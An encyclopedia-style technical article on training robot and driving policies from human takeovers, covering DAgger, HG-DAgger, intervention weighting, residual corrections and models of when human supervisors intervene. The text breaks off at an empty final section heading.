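# Learning from human takeovers and corrective interventions in imitation and reinforcement learning

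## What a takeover is and what it records

Learning from takeovers is a group of methods for training cars, robots and other machines that act in many small steps. A person, called the supervisor, watches the machine while a learned control rule, called the policy, runs it. When the machine nears trouble, the supervisor takes control, steers it back to safety and returns control to the policy. Taking control is called a takeover, though many papers call it an intervention. A training algorithm later uses the record to improve the policy. In simulations, a program often acts as the supervisor.

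The methods draw on two older branches of machine learning: imitation learning, which trains a policy from a teacher's input, and reinforcement learning, which trains it by trial and error against a numerical score. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) uses "interactive imitation learning" for methods in which a teacher gives feedback during learning, whether by demonstrating, correcting or grading. *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern, 2018) sorts such feedback by who has control. The human has control during a demonstration, the machine has it while a human grades its behaviour, and control passes back and forth between them when the human can take over.

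### Terms and notation

The mathematics treats driving as a chain of separate decisions, one per time step.

- The state, s, is the situation at one step, such as the car's position, heading and speed and the obstacles around it. The policy usually receives only part of the state, through its sensors.
- An action, a, is the command at that step, such as a steering angle.
- The policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state, written a = π(s).
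- The reward, r(s, a), is a number that scores one step.
- The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards, so that a reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times its size. With γ = 0.99, a penalty 20 steps ahead counts for about 82% of its full size.
- The value function, V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], is the average total of discounted rewards from state s onward under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the same total when the first action is a and the policy chooses every action after it. A learned estimate of either is a critic.

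Imitation learning does not need a reward, because it learns from the teacher's actions instead. This is much of its appeal, since demonstrating how to take a bend is easier than writing a formula that scores it.

### Why copying demonstrations fails

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. An expert performs the task, a recorder stores each state with the expert's action, and supervised learning fits a policy that predicts the action from the state. When the policy then performs the task itself, it can make compounding errors. In driving, for example, a small steering error takes the car to a position the expert never occupied. The policy has no examples from that position, so it errs more and takes the car further off course.

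*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple way to see how fast the damage from errors grows. Suppose the policy makes an error with probability ε at each step and never recovers from its first error. The earlier that error comes, the more of the run is lost, and for small ε the average loss over T steps is roughly εT²/2. With ε = 0.001, the policy loses about 4.9 steps on average in a run of 100 and about 18.8 in a run of 200, so doubling the run nearly quadruples the loss. If the policy instead lost only five steps to each error before recovering, the averages would be about 0.5 and 1.

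Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give bounds for both cases. If each step costs at most 1, a policy with error rate ε on the expert's states can incur up to T²ε more cost than the expert over a run of T steps. A policy with error rate ε on the states it reaches itself incurs at most uTε more, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from the next step on. On an open road, an expert can undo a bad steering command within a few steps, so u is small and the bound grows linearly with the length of the run. Beside a cliff, u can be as large as T, which makes the two bounds equal.

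Their remedy was DAgger (dataset aggregation). In the first round, the expert controls the system and the algorithm trains a policy to imitate the expert. In each later round, the current policy takes control, and the expert supplies the right action for every state it visits. The algorithm adds these labelled states to all the earlier data and trains the next policy on the combined set. (An optional setting executes the expert's action instead of the policy's at randomly chosen times.) The training data thus come to include the states that the policy reaches through its own mistakes.

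Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing video game, on a floating track that the kart could fall off. A policy trained only on the expert's laps did not improve with more of them, because the laps were nearly alike and contained no examples of recovering from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding one lap of data, the policy never fell off. In a Super Mario game, the policy trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and never showed how to get free.

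The contrast between quadratic and linear growth is less general than it first looked. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that cloning can reach linear growth without interaction. Their result requires a deterministic expert, a learner that can represent the expert's policy and applies the same rule at every time step, and a training loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gives to the expert's action. They also showed that, under these conditions, querying the expert online gives no general advantage without further assumptions.

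Steering complicates this, because a steering angle can take any value in a range, so a learner will almost never match the expert's exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed control problems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitating policy grows exponentially with the length of the run, even though the machine by itself would damp out disturbances. Policies that commit to several actions at a time, or that sample from a richer distribution of actions, did better in their simulations. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also remove the problem when the expert keeps the system stable. But if the machine's own dynamics can be unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case.

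These are worst cases. On a simulated walking robot, also with continuous actions, Foster and colleagues found that the cloned policy's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run. But someone training a car can't be sure the same will hold, and data from off the expert's path protects directly against a growing shortfall. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) adds another reason to query an expert during the learner's runs. When the expert's actions are noisy, local queries can avoid training on demonstrations that the noise has contaminated throughout.

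### Labelling from the passenger seat

DAgger is unnatural for a human expert because the policy drives while the person must keep supplying the correct steering angle through a wheel that does not steer the car. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012) describes this difficulty for pilots labelling the flight of a small drone. They could easily choose between left and right, but they could not judge how hard to turn without feeling the drone respond, so the experimenters had to add a line to the video image that slid sideways with the joystick. Their corrections also came late because they had to react to whatever the drone did. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016) later found that the labels people give this way can be highly inconsistent.

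Letting the person's action through some of the time does not fix this. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that random switching feels to the driver like a delay in the controls, and that people who sense they have lost authority tend to overcorrect. Switching control between two drivers can even make the car unstable when each driver is stable alone. In their simulated driving test, DAgger's policies became erratic in the later rounds, as the policy's share of control rose. They suspected that the labels had worsened, though the test did not isolate that cause. It is also dangerous to let a half-trained policy drive a real car while the person who can see a crash coming has little or no control over the wheel.

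A takeover removes the split authority. Either the policy has the car or the human does, and the human decides when to switch, which is the arrangement that Kelly and colleagues built HG-DAgger around. They describe the decision with a gate, g(s), which equals 1 when the human is in control and 0 when the policy is. The action that reaches the wheels is then

g(s) · a_human + (1 − g(s)) · a_policy.

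Ideally, the gate switches to 1 exactly when the car leaves the permitted set, the states in which the supervisor is content to leave the policy in control. Only the supervisor's judgement defines this set, and the takeovers are evidence of where its boundary lies.

### The four parts of a takeover

Suppose a policy drives a car and makes ten decisions a second. At step 30 the car starts to drift toward the edge of its lane. The human supervisor takes over at step 50, steers back to the middle, and hands control back at step 65. The policy therefore chose the actions at steps 0 to 49, and the supervisor chose those at steps 50 to 64.

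| Part | Steps | In control | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-up | 30 to 49 | Policy | Behaviour that led to trouble |
| Moment of takeover | 50 | Passes to the human | Where the supervisor's tolerance ended |
| Recovery segment | 50 to 64 | Human | How to get back from a bad state |
| Handback | 65 | Returns to the policy | A state the supervisor considers safe again |

The takeover rate depends on what one counts. Over these 65 steps the human drove for 15, or 23%, but took over only once.

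*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends that a log keep the policy's stretches separate from the human's and record the trigger for the takeover, the outcome, and both the action the policy proposed and the one the machine executed. Between steps 50 and 64 those two actions differ, so a log that stores only the executed action doesn't show what the policy proposed. The survey also counts a run that succeeds after a takeover as assisted, even if the policy completes the last stretch alone.

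The run-up is harder to mark than the table suggests, because the log shows only that the human acted at step 50, not that the drift began at step 30. *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) takes a fixed number of steps before the takeover as evidence of the failing behaviour, and other methods do much the same. In the car's log, a window of 15 steps would cover steps 35 to 49 and miss the first half-second of drift, while a window of 30 would include ten steps of good driving.

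The moment of takeover shows when and where the problem occurred. According to *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022), it also shows when the human stopped trusting the robot and which states are risky. But the actions right at the switch are poor examples to imitate. A training system described in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which pools data from 96 robots, filters its human data to reduce the influence of hesitation and abrupt movements as the operator takes over. With dexterous robot hands, the switch itself can cause problems. *ROVE* (2026) cites work in which a mismatch between the operator's pose and the robot's caused a sudden jump and worse behaviour afterwards.

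In the recovery segment, the human shows what to do in a state that ordinary demonstrations rarely contain, though exactly what they are showing may be unclear. Pulling an arm away from a hot surface protects the robot without advancing the task, and *Physical AI* warns that such withdrawals and true task recoveries teach different things. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) require operators to work in two separate steps, first moving the robot back to a familiar state and then completing the current part of the task. They call only the first step "recovery". *Q-OIL* (2026) found in experiments that people's corrective actions are often suboptimal.

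The handback has drawn less attention than the other parts. It marks a state that the supervisor judges safe enough for the policy, so it gives a second piece of evidence about the permitted set, this time from inside it. The steps that follow are hard to use as data because the car is now somewhere that the policy might never have reached alone. Hu and colleagues end the run at that point to avoid collecting later stages of a task under a mixture of human and policy control.

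Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, treat the absence of intervention as a sign that the policy's action was good enough, even if the expert would have chosen another. This interpretation fits steps 0 to 29 well, but not steps 30 to 49, when the supervisor still did not intervene as the car drifted, perhaps from inattention or perhaps to see whether the policy would correct itself. Steps without intervention are plentiful and require no steering from the supervisor, but each is weaker evidence than a takeover.

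### Emergency stops and requests for help

An emergency stop halts the run without showing what should have been done. Had the supervisor pressed a stop button at step 50, the log would contain the run-up and the moment of stopping, but no recovery segment or handback. Spencer and colleagues proved that a learner can learn to stay in good-enough states from such yes-or-no signals alone, provided that some policy available to it can do so. However, the signals don't show how to correct a car that is already drifting. Waytowich and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement in which the human blocks a dangerous action and substitutes another, and the learner also receives a negative reward.

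Some robots request a takeover themselves, usually when a measure of their confidence falls below a threshold. The timing of the takeover then reflects the policy's uncertainty and gives little information about the supervisor's judgement. Such a robot would not request help if its policy were confident while drifting toward the edge of the lane.

### Five uses for one log

Training methods differ mainly in which of these steps they use and what they take them to mean.

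- They can imitate the recovery, by training the policy to reproduce the human's actions in the states of steps 50 to 64.
- They can read the timing, marking the steps shortly before 50 as bad and the undisturbed steps before those as good enough.
- They can treat the takeover itself as a penalty, attaching a negative reward to step 50 and training the policy to avoid such moments.
- They can rank the human's action above the one that the policy proposed in the same state, which requires a log that kept both.
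- They can use the corrections to guide reinforcement learning toward a separate task reward. This calls for off-policy learning, which can use actions that someone other than the current policy chose, so all 65 steps can serve as data.

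## When people take over, and how good their corrections are

All five uses of the log depend on an assumption about why the supervisor took over when they did. If the person in the example took over at step 50 because the car reached a position they never accept, the position is the useful evidence. If they watched the car drift for two seconds before losing patience, the useful evidence is in steps 30 to 49, and a stricter person might have acted at step 40. Researchers write these assumptions down as gates, which they use to interpret real takeovers and to program the simulated supervisors that replace people in much of the research.

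### Four models of the gate

In the simplest gate, from Kelly and colleagues, the supervisor takes over (g(s) = 1) whenever the state lies outside the permitted set. Because the gate depends only on the state, the supervisor always takes over at the same boundary, whether the car drifted there quickly or slowly. Spencer and colleagues test the state and action together, so a sharp turn toward the verge can trigger a takeover even from the middle of the lane. Neither version allows for reaction time, and Kelly and colleagues warn that their method does not suit settings where a person cannot quickly recognise danger and respond.

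Other gates compare the policy's action with the one the supervisor would have chosen. In the simulations of Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, a method that penalises takeovers, the supervisor takes over with probability β when

Q_ref(s, a_human) > Q_ref(s, a_policy) + δ,

and with probability 1 − β otherwise. Q_ref is the value function the supervisor judges by, and δ is the gap they tolerate. Judging and acting are separate here, so the model covers people who can see that a robot is going wrong but could not do the task well themselves.

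Q_ref measures an action's value if a good policy acts from the next step on, so one bad steering command on an open road barely lowers it. For the drifting car, the value gap therefore stays small while the car crosses the lane and grows only near the edge. A supervisor with a very small δ would take over at about step 30, and one with a large δ only at the last moment.

The randomness is also unrealistic. Luo and colleagues suggest a β close to 1, such as 0.95, which leaves a 5% chance of a needless takeover at every step. Such a supervisor would have only a 21% chance of not taking over during the 30 good steps before the drift. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not fully represent people, and also tested their method with a human operator.

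Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, turn the same comparison into a smooth probability. For a given human action, the chance of a takeover is

Φ(Q(s, a_human) − E[Q(s, a_expected)] − c),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The middle term uses the action the person expects from the robot, because a supervisor can't see an action before it happens. The constant c is the effort of taking over. In a ten-person test with a robot arm, this model predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. But Korkmaz and Bıyık note that it leaves out people who wait to see whether the robot will recover.

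A running total can represent that waiting. In the model of Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, the supervisor attaches a cost to each step and takes over at step t when

c(s_{t−w}, a_{t−w}) + … + c(s_t, a_t) > α.

Here w sets how far back the supervisor looks, and α is their tolerance. Suppose each step of drift adds 1 to the total and the window covers 30 steps. A supervisor with α = 9 takes over at step 40, and one with α = 19 at step 50. If the window covered only 15 steps, the more tolerant supervisor would never take over, because the total could not pass 15. A single grave error can also exceed α and trigger a takeover immediately.

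*Q-OIL* proposes a gate based on progress. A takeover becomes more likely when

V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < θ,

where V is the value of a state under a well-trained policy, so it normally rises as the task nears completion. The researchers fitted the model to human data and obtained k = 9 steps and θ = −0.158. If drifting lowered the car's value by 0.02 per step, this condition would first hold at step 38. At 0.015 per step, the fall over nine steps would never exceed 0.135, and the condition would not hold however far the car drifted. The running total would still catch that slow drift, provided its window was long enough.

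### What eight supervisors did

The human data came from a pilot study in which eight people, all familiar with operating robots remotely, each supervised a simulated arm while it learned three manipulation tasks. Participants watched two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, roughly 40,000 of them under human control. The researchers trained a separate reference policy and value function for each task and used them to score both the robot's actions and the human ones.

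The value of a single robot action, as a fraction of the value of the reference policy's action, was nearly identical before takeovers and at other times. But progress over several steps was lower before takeovers for every participant, and value tended to level off or fall. This counts against the value-gap gate. It is weaker evidence about the permitted set, because the one-step comparison measured the quality of actions, not how dangerous the states were.

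According to the study's appendix, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers had told them to do so, the study partly measured how well they followed instructions. The one-step comparison also barely registers most mistakes, because with a discount factor of 0.99, an action that wastes one step lowers the value by only 1%. And people may well be less patient with a drifting car than with an arm that hovers over an object, because the car may leave the road while the arm usually just loses time.

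### The quality of the corrections

The reference value function rated the human's action above the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Choosing between the two at random would have given 50%. The researchers also estimated how much longer the task would take after a given action than after the best one, using the ratio

n(s, a) / n(s, a*),

where n is the number of steps left to the goal and a* is the reference policy's action. The average was 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for ordinary human demonstrations. Many recovery segments were also slow or counterproductive: 83.0% made less progress per step than the reference policy would have, and 30.1% ended further from the goal than they began.

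These scores depend on how accurate the reference value function is. One small arm movement should rarely triple the remaining time if a good policy acts from the next step on. The average of 3.16 may therefore come partly from states very close to the goal, where a few extra steps raise the ratio a lot, or from errors in the estimated values of movements that the reference policy seldom tried.

In the states where people had intervened, the finished policy also preferred different actions from the corrections, and the reference value function rated those actions at least as high. Yet both the people and the finished policy succeeded in roughly 70–80% of attempts. The researchers attribute the difference to the tasks having several solutions. A person may keep moving the gripper toward the left side of an object while the policy is learning to grasp it from the right. The correction then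 fits the person's approach but disrupts the policy's, and a learner that copies it strictly may mix the two.

The study's results may be worse than they would be for driving, because a driver holding a steering wheel has far more practice, and gets better feedback from the machine, than someone moving a gripper with a 3D mouse. Still, the study gives good reason not to treat a correction as expert behaviour just because a human supplied it.

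### Testing the progress-aware model

The researchers tested the progress gate on human data they had not used to fit it. Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that occurred, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the model predicted.

| Model of the supervisor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Value gap for a single action | 0.114 | 0.449 |
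| Progress over nine steps | 0.175 | 0.606 |

The progress gate did best, but more than four in five of its predicted takeovers were false alarms, and it missed about four in ten real ones. Its threshold is negative, so it predicts a takeover only when value falls. It therefore misses a robot that hovers in place, getting neither closer to the goal nor further from it, even though people were found to step in when progress stalls.

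The model's most striking result came from a different test, which asked whether simulated supervisors rank training algorithms in the same order as people do. Four participants supervised six algorithms on two tasks, for 48 runs in all, and the researchers ordered the algorithms by final success rate. They then repeated the exercise with simulated supervisors and compared the orders using Spearman's rank correlation,

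ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an algorithm's two ranks and n is the number of algorithms. The progress-aware supervisor scored 1.0, meaning that the two orders were identical. Random takeovers and the value-gap gate agreed less well with people. The value-gap gate favoured HG-DAgger, for example. This matters for the whole field, because a researcher who tests only with simulated supervisors could pick the wrong algorithm.

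A random order of the six algorithms would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching the human one, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the perfect score. The score is still fragile, because swapping two neighbours would have reduced it to 0.94 and each algorithm's human rank is based on only eight runs. Two of the six algorithms failed to learn within the allotted steps under human supervision, so their relative order means little. Three of the others were closely related: Q-OIL, a variant of it, and a baseline identical to Q-OIL without its bonus for corrections. The test therefore supports using the progress gate to compare similar algorithms on similar tasks. It does not establish that people decide when to take over in this way, since a simulated supervisor could produce the right ranking while taking over at the wrong moments.

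Eight people can't settle that question either. Even if they had been a random sample of supervisors and all eight had shown the same pattern, nearly a third of supervisors might still not show it, at the usual 95% confidence level. Small samples are normal in related research. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, reviewed 195 papers on systems that combine human and robot control and found a median of 10 participants among studies with more than two.

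### Novices and experienced operators

People also differ in when they intervene. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 novice, 11 intermediate and 5 experienced operators. Each watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems and could intervene once in each, by setting a point for the robot to drive to. This is a lighter intervention than a takeover, because the robot still does the driving. Everyone saw the same recorded run until they intervened, so differences in timing came from the people.

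Novices intervened earlier than the other two groups, and their timing varied less. They reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped moving, whereas more experienced people gave the robot time to free itself. Expertise accounted for about 10% of the variation in timing after setting aside the variation due to the tunnels (F(2, 96) = 5.35, p = 0.006, partial eta squared = 0.10). The tunnels had a larger effect (partial eta squared = 0.31).

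The p-value is probably too low. The 27 people produced 108 runs, and subtracting the 12 combinations of group and tunnel gives the test's 96 degrees of freedom. So the analysis appears to have treated each person's four runs as independent, although a patient person is likely to be patient in all four. There were only five experienced operators, so one or two unusual people could also shift that group's result considerably.

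Earlier interventions were not more helpful. Jiang and colleagues ran the simulation onward from each intervention and measured how much of the tunnels the robot then explored. The robot explored more with help from either of the more experienced groups than it did alone, but novices made no significant difference (p = 0.13). In one tunnel system, the robot did better without any human help. Confidence ratings would not have identified the useful interventions either. Among the 19 participants who gave them, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10 and experienced operators 6.8.

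An algorithm that assumes every takeover marks the boundary of the same permitted set would therefore learn a different boundary from each group. The novices' boundary would look well defined because they timed their takeovers consistently, even though they often intervened when the robot might have recovered by itself.

### Trust, delay and attention

The same person may also apply different standards to different robots. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 60 people supervised a robot arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm toward a different hole. Without corrections, the robot would have succeeded in 25% of attempts for half the participants and 75% for the rest.

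In Wang and colleagues' study, people tended to withhold necessary corrections from the poor robot (p < 0.0001) and were more likely to give the good robot unnecessary ones (p = 0.017). The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would overcorrect the poor robot and trust the good one too much. Fatigue may partly explain the result, since the poor robot needed 48 corrections per session and the good one only 16.

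During training, a policy usually starts out more like the poor robot and becomes more like the good one. If supervisors behave as they did in this experiment, the absence of a takeover is weaker evidence of good driving early in training than later. Zhu and colleagues assume the opposite, that people grow more patient as the policy improves and they come to trust it. Neither study settles the question, because Wang's robot never improved during a session, and Zhu and colleagues gave their experts a target tolerance that rose during training.

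Some delay is unintentional. Zhu and colleagues watched experts supervise a simulated car and saw them react too late, wait for recoveries that never came, and take control when a crash was already unavoidable. They did not time these delays, but they tested how delay affects training by running HG-DAgger on equally large sets of takeovers by a simulated supervisor of a humanoid robot. Average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. A late takeover teaches the policy how to escape serious trouble but not how to avoid it. Luo and colleagues give the example of a driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision.

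People can also react before a robot makes a mistake. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes people giving a robot negative feedback for what it seems about to do, much as someone shouts at a child walking toward a busy street. If supervisors also take over in anticipation, the steps before a takeover may contain no mistake.

Research on drivers defines delay precisely, but usually for takeovers that the car requests. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input. This leaves out the time a supervisor needs to notice a problem unprompted. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reports that, even with an alert, drivers who were more aware of the situation made faster immediate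 responses, such as looking back at the road. Without an alert, an inattentive supervisor may miss the problem entirely.

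## Imitating the recovery

The most direct way to learn from a takeover is to treat the human's actions as correct and train the policy to copy them. HG-DAgger (Kelly et al., 2018) does this without checking how good the corrections are. Many later methods also copy the human's actions but change how much weight they give each step of the log.

### How HG-DAgger works

Kelly and colleagues first train the policy with behaviour cloning, because an untrained policy would mostly visit states that a competent one never reaches. They then repeat three steps.

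1. The current policy drives, and the supervisor takes over whenever the car leaves the permitted set.
2. During the recovery segment, the system records what the policy's sensors receive at each step, together with the human's action. It collects no training examples while the policy is in control.
3. As in DAgger, the algorithm adds the new examples to all the earlier data and trains the next policy on the combined set.

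Round i therefore adds the set

D_i = {(o_t, a_human) : g(s_t) = 1},

where o_t is the policy's observation at step t. The gate depends on the full state, s_t, because the human can see things that the policy can't. If a driver brakes for a pedestrian whom the car's sensors miss, the new example pairs an apparently empty road with hard braking.

In the drifting-car log, only steps 50 to 64 qualify. HG-DAgger keeps those 15 and discards the other 50, including 30 steps of good driving. Only the original demonstrations can then teach the policy not to drift in the first place. (HG-DAgger also logs the policy's uncertainty at each takeover, as a way of estimating which states are risky.)

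### The driving tests

The test road had two lanes in one direction, with a stationary car roughly every 30 metres in a randomly chosen lane. The policy received seven numbers: the vehicle's distance from the median, its heading and speed, the distances to both edges of its lane, and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane. The policy had to weave between the obstacles by setting a steering angle and a speed.

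Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and with further behaviour cloning. All three started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 labelled steps, and then had five rounds of training that each added 2,000 labels. HG-DAgger's last round was shorter because by then the policy could avoid trouble without help. In DAgger's first round, the car had an 85% chance of carrying out the human's action at each step, and by the fifth round the chance was 44%.

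In simulation on eight obstacle layouts, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two methods, as measured by collisions and road departures per metre. The comparison equalised the number of labels but not the amount of driving. If every run yielded 15 labels from 65 steps, as in the example, HG-DAgger would need about 8,700 steps to collect 2,000 labels, which is more than 14 minutes of driving at ten steps a second. DAgger labels every step, so it would need just over three minutes.

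The researchers also trained and tested policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. A safety driver monitored the car while a second driver, who could see the simulated obstacles, used a spare steering wheel and pedals. Turning the wheel took control from the policy, and pressing a button returned it. Over the first 5,000 recorded samples, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, while HG-DAgger's had no collisions and stayed on the road. The distribution of HG-DAgger's steering angles was also 21% closer to the human's than DAgger's was.

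Kelly and colleagues warn that they had too little on-vehicle data for these results to carry much statistical weight, and treat them only as a reason for further testing. The published rates imply that the cloning and DAgger tests each covered about a kilometre. A car that averages one collision per kilometre has a 37% chance of driving a kilometre without any, so HG-DAgger's advantage over DAgger could easily be luck. Luck is less likely to explain why cloning left the road six times and HG-DAgger never did, but that difference doesn't show that HG-DAgger is better than DAgger.

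### Weighting the steps

Discarding the policy's own steps is riskier for robot arms than for cars. Many steering angles will keep a car on the road, but a small error can stop an arm from threading a rod through a ring. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) use the term "bottlenecks" for the parts of a task that demand such precision. They argue that a policy retrained without its own steps may behave quite differently from the one people corrected. It may then make new mistakes in states that no correction covers.

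Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), keeps the human's steps in one set, D_I, and the policy's in another, D_R. It draws equally from both and minimises

‖π(s_I) − a_I‖² + ‖π(s_R) − a_R‖².

The first term trains the policy to copy the corrections. The second trains it to repeat what it did when nobody intervened, which keeps the new policy close to the old one. Equal sampling gives each human step |D_R| / |D_I| times the weight of a policy step. In the drifting-car log, this ratio is 50/15, or about 3.3.

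Mandlekar and colleagues derive this approach by treating the supervisor as someone who shapes the training data to maximise

E_q[log R(τ)] − KL(q ‖ p_π).

Here q is the distribution of recorded runs, R(τ) is the total reward of a run τ, and the KL term measures how far the recorded runs depart from those the policy would produce alone. When a supervisor takes over only at bottlenecks, the reward is high because the run succeeds, and the KL term is small because most of the run is still the policy's own behaviour. Training on the human steps alone loses the second benefit.

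In the tests, people corrected a simulated robot arm by moving a smartphone. One operator worked on threading and three on loading a coffee machine. Each began with 30 demonstrations, and every method then received the same amount of additional human data.

| Training method | Success, threading | Success, coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
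| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| IWR without equal sampling | 74.7% | Not reported |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

HG-DAgger did about as well as collecting more demonstrations. Keeping the policy's steps made little difference on threading until the researchers also balanced the two sets. IWR also reached 87.3% when trained on the threading data that the operator had gathered for HG-DAgger, so better data does not explain its lead. All these figures come from the best saved version of each policy, so they probably overstate what a user would get.

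IWR has an obvious weakness in the drifting-car example. Of the policy's 50 steps, 20 belong to the drift, so a fifth of the total training weight goes to the behaviour that made the takeover necessary. Liu and colleagues tackle this in their system, Sirius, by sorting steps into four classes: demonstrations, human corrections, the steps just before a takeover, and the policy's other steps. Each step in class c receives the weight

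w(c) = P_target(c) / P_data(c),

where P_data is the class's actual share of the data and P_target is the share it should have. Corrections get a target of one half and the 15 steps before each takeover get zero. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and the policy's other steps make up the rest. Liu and colleagues chose 15 steps because their operator took about two seconds to react, or roughly 15 robot actions.

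If the drifting-car log were the only training data, the three methods would divide their weight as follows.

| Steps | Behaviour | HG-DAgger | IWR | Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | Good driving by the policy | 0% | 30% | 43% |
| 30 to 34 | Start of the drift | 0% | 5% | 7% |
| 35 to 49 | Rest of the drift | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| 50 to 64 | Human recovery | 100% | 50% | 50% |

A slower supervisor would leave more of the drift in Sirius's training data.

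After three rounds, Sirius had the highest success rate on all four tasks, two simulated and two on a real arm. It beat the best earlier method by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real arm, where each method had one training run and 32 test attempts. When Liu and colleagues varied the share given to corrections in simulation, success peaked at one half. They suggest that a smaller share wastes the corrections and a larger one makes the data less varied. They also found that keeping only 500 runs per task worked as well as or better than keeping all of them, which meant more than 1,600 on one task and more than 3,000 on the other. They discarded the runs with the fewest interventions first. But each task had a single human operator, so the best settings may differ for other people.

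### Learning a separate correction

Another way to preserve what a policy already does well is to leave it unchanged and train a second policy, called a residual policy, to adjust its actions. *TRANSIC* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used this approach with a robot arm that had learned furniture assembly in simulation but often failed with real parts.

An operator watched the arm and decided at each step whether to correct it. The system recorded the arm's joint positions, q, before and after each correction, and the residual policy learned to predict the difference:

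a_res = q_after − q_before.

The residual policy's training loss was −E[log π_res(a_res | o)], the negative log-likelihood of the human's corrections. Its input, o, included the base policy's proposed action as well as the sensor readings. A separate classifier, the learned gate, took over the human's role of deciding when to apply a correction. People corrected only about 20% of steps, so a residual policy trained on every step would learn mostly to make no correction. On a task of screwing in a table leg, the robot succeeded in 85% of attempts with the learned gate and 55% without it.

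Across four tasks, with 20 attempts at each, the combined policy succeeded in an average of 81% of attempts, compared with 46% for IWR, about 43% for HG-DAgger, and 34% for the base policy before any corrections. On one task, grasping a table leg, training on the corrections with either standard method made the policy worse. The base policy had succeeded in 60% of attempts, but the rate fell to 40% with IWR and 30% with HG-DAgger. Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop to forgetting, meaning that training on the corrections overwrote skills the policy already had.

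More corrections did not reliably help IWR either. On the same grasping task, its success rate fell from 65% with half the data to 40% with all of it, while the residual method's rose from 80% to 95%. IWR's drop was only five fewer successes in 20 attempts, so some of it may be due to chance.

*Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) combines a residual policy with force sensing for tasks with sustained contact. A person gives the robot small, gentle corrections while its policy keeps running, so the person never takes over completely. The method improved the base policy's success rate by more than 50% on two tasks, flipping a book and assembling a belt, and outperformed fine-tuning and retraining from scratch.

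### Diffusion policies and vision-language-action models

A policy trained with squared error, as in IWR, can fail when there are several good ways to act. Suppose a supervisor steers left around an obstacle half the time and right the other half. The single action that minimises squared error is the average of the two, which goes straight into the obstacle. Diffusion policies avoid this by gradually turning random noise into an action, so different starting noise can lead to a left or right turn. They usually generate a short sequence of actions at once. The policy in *BlenDAgger* (2026) plans 16 actions and carries out eight before planning again.

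Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large pretrained models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions. Many of them use flow matching, which trains a network to move from noise toward a recorded action. HG-DAgger needs little adjustment for these models because it changes the training set but not the loss. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), which describes a VLA for desktop tasks, keeps the original flow-matching loss and gives corrections the same sampling weight as demonstrations. It uses only the human-controlled steps from successful episodes. This excludes corrections that failed to save the task, but a successful episode can still contain a clumsy correction.

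*DexHiL* (2026), which trains a VLA to control a dexterous hand, gives corrections extra weight, much as IWR does. From each episode with takeovers, it keeps only the data from the last takeover to the end of the task, so it discards a failed correction if the operator had to step in again. *FlowDAgger* (2026) applies the training signal from a correction to the noise from which the policy generates an action, instead of to the action itself.

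### The jump at takeover

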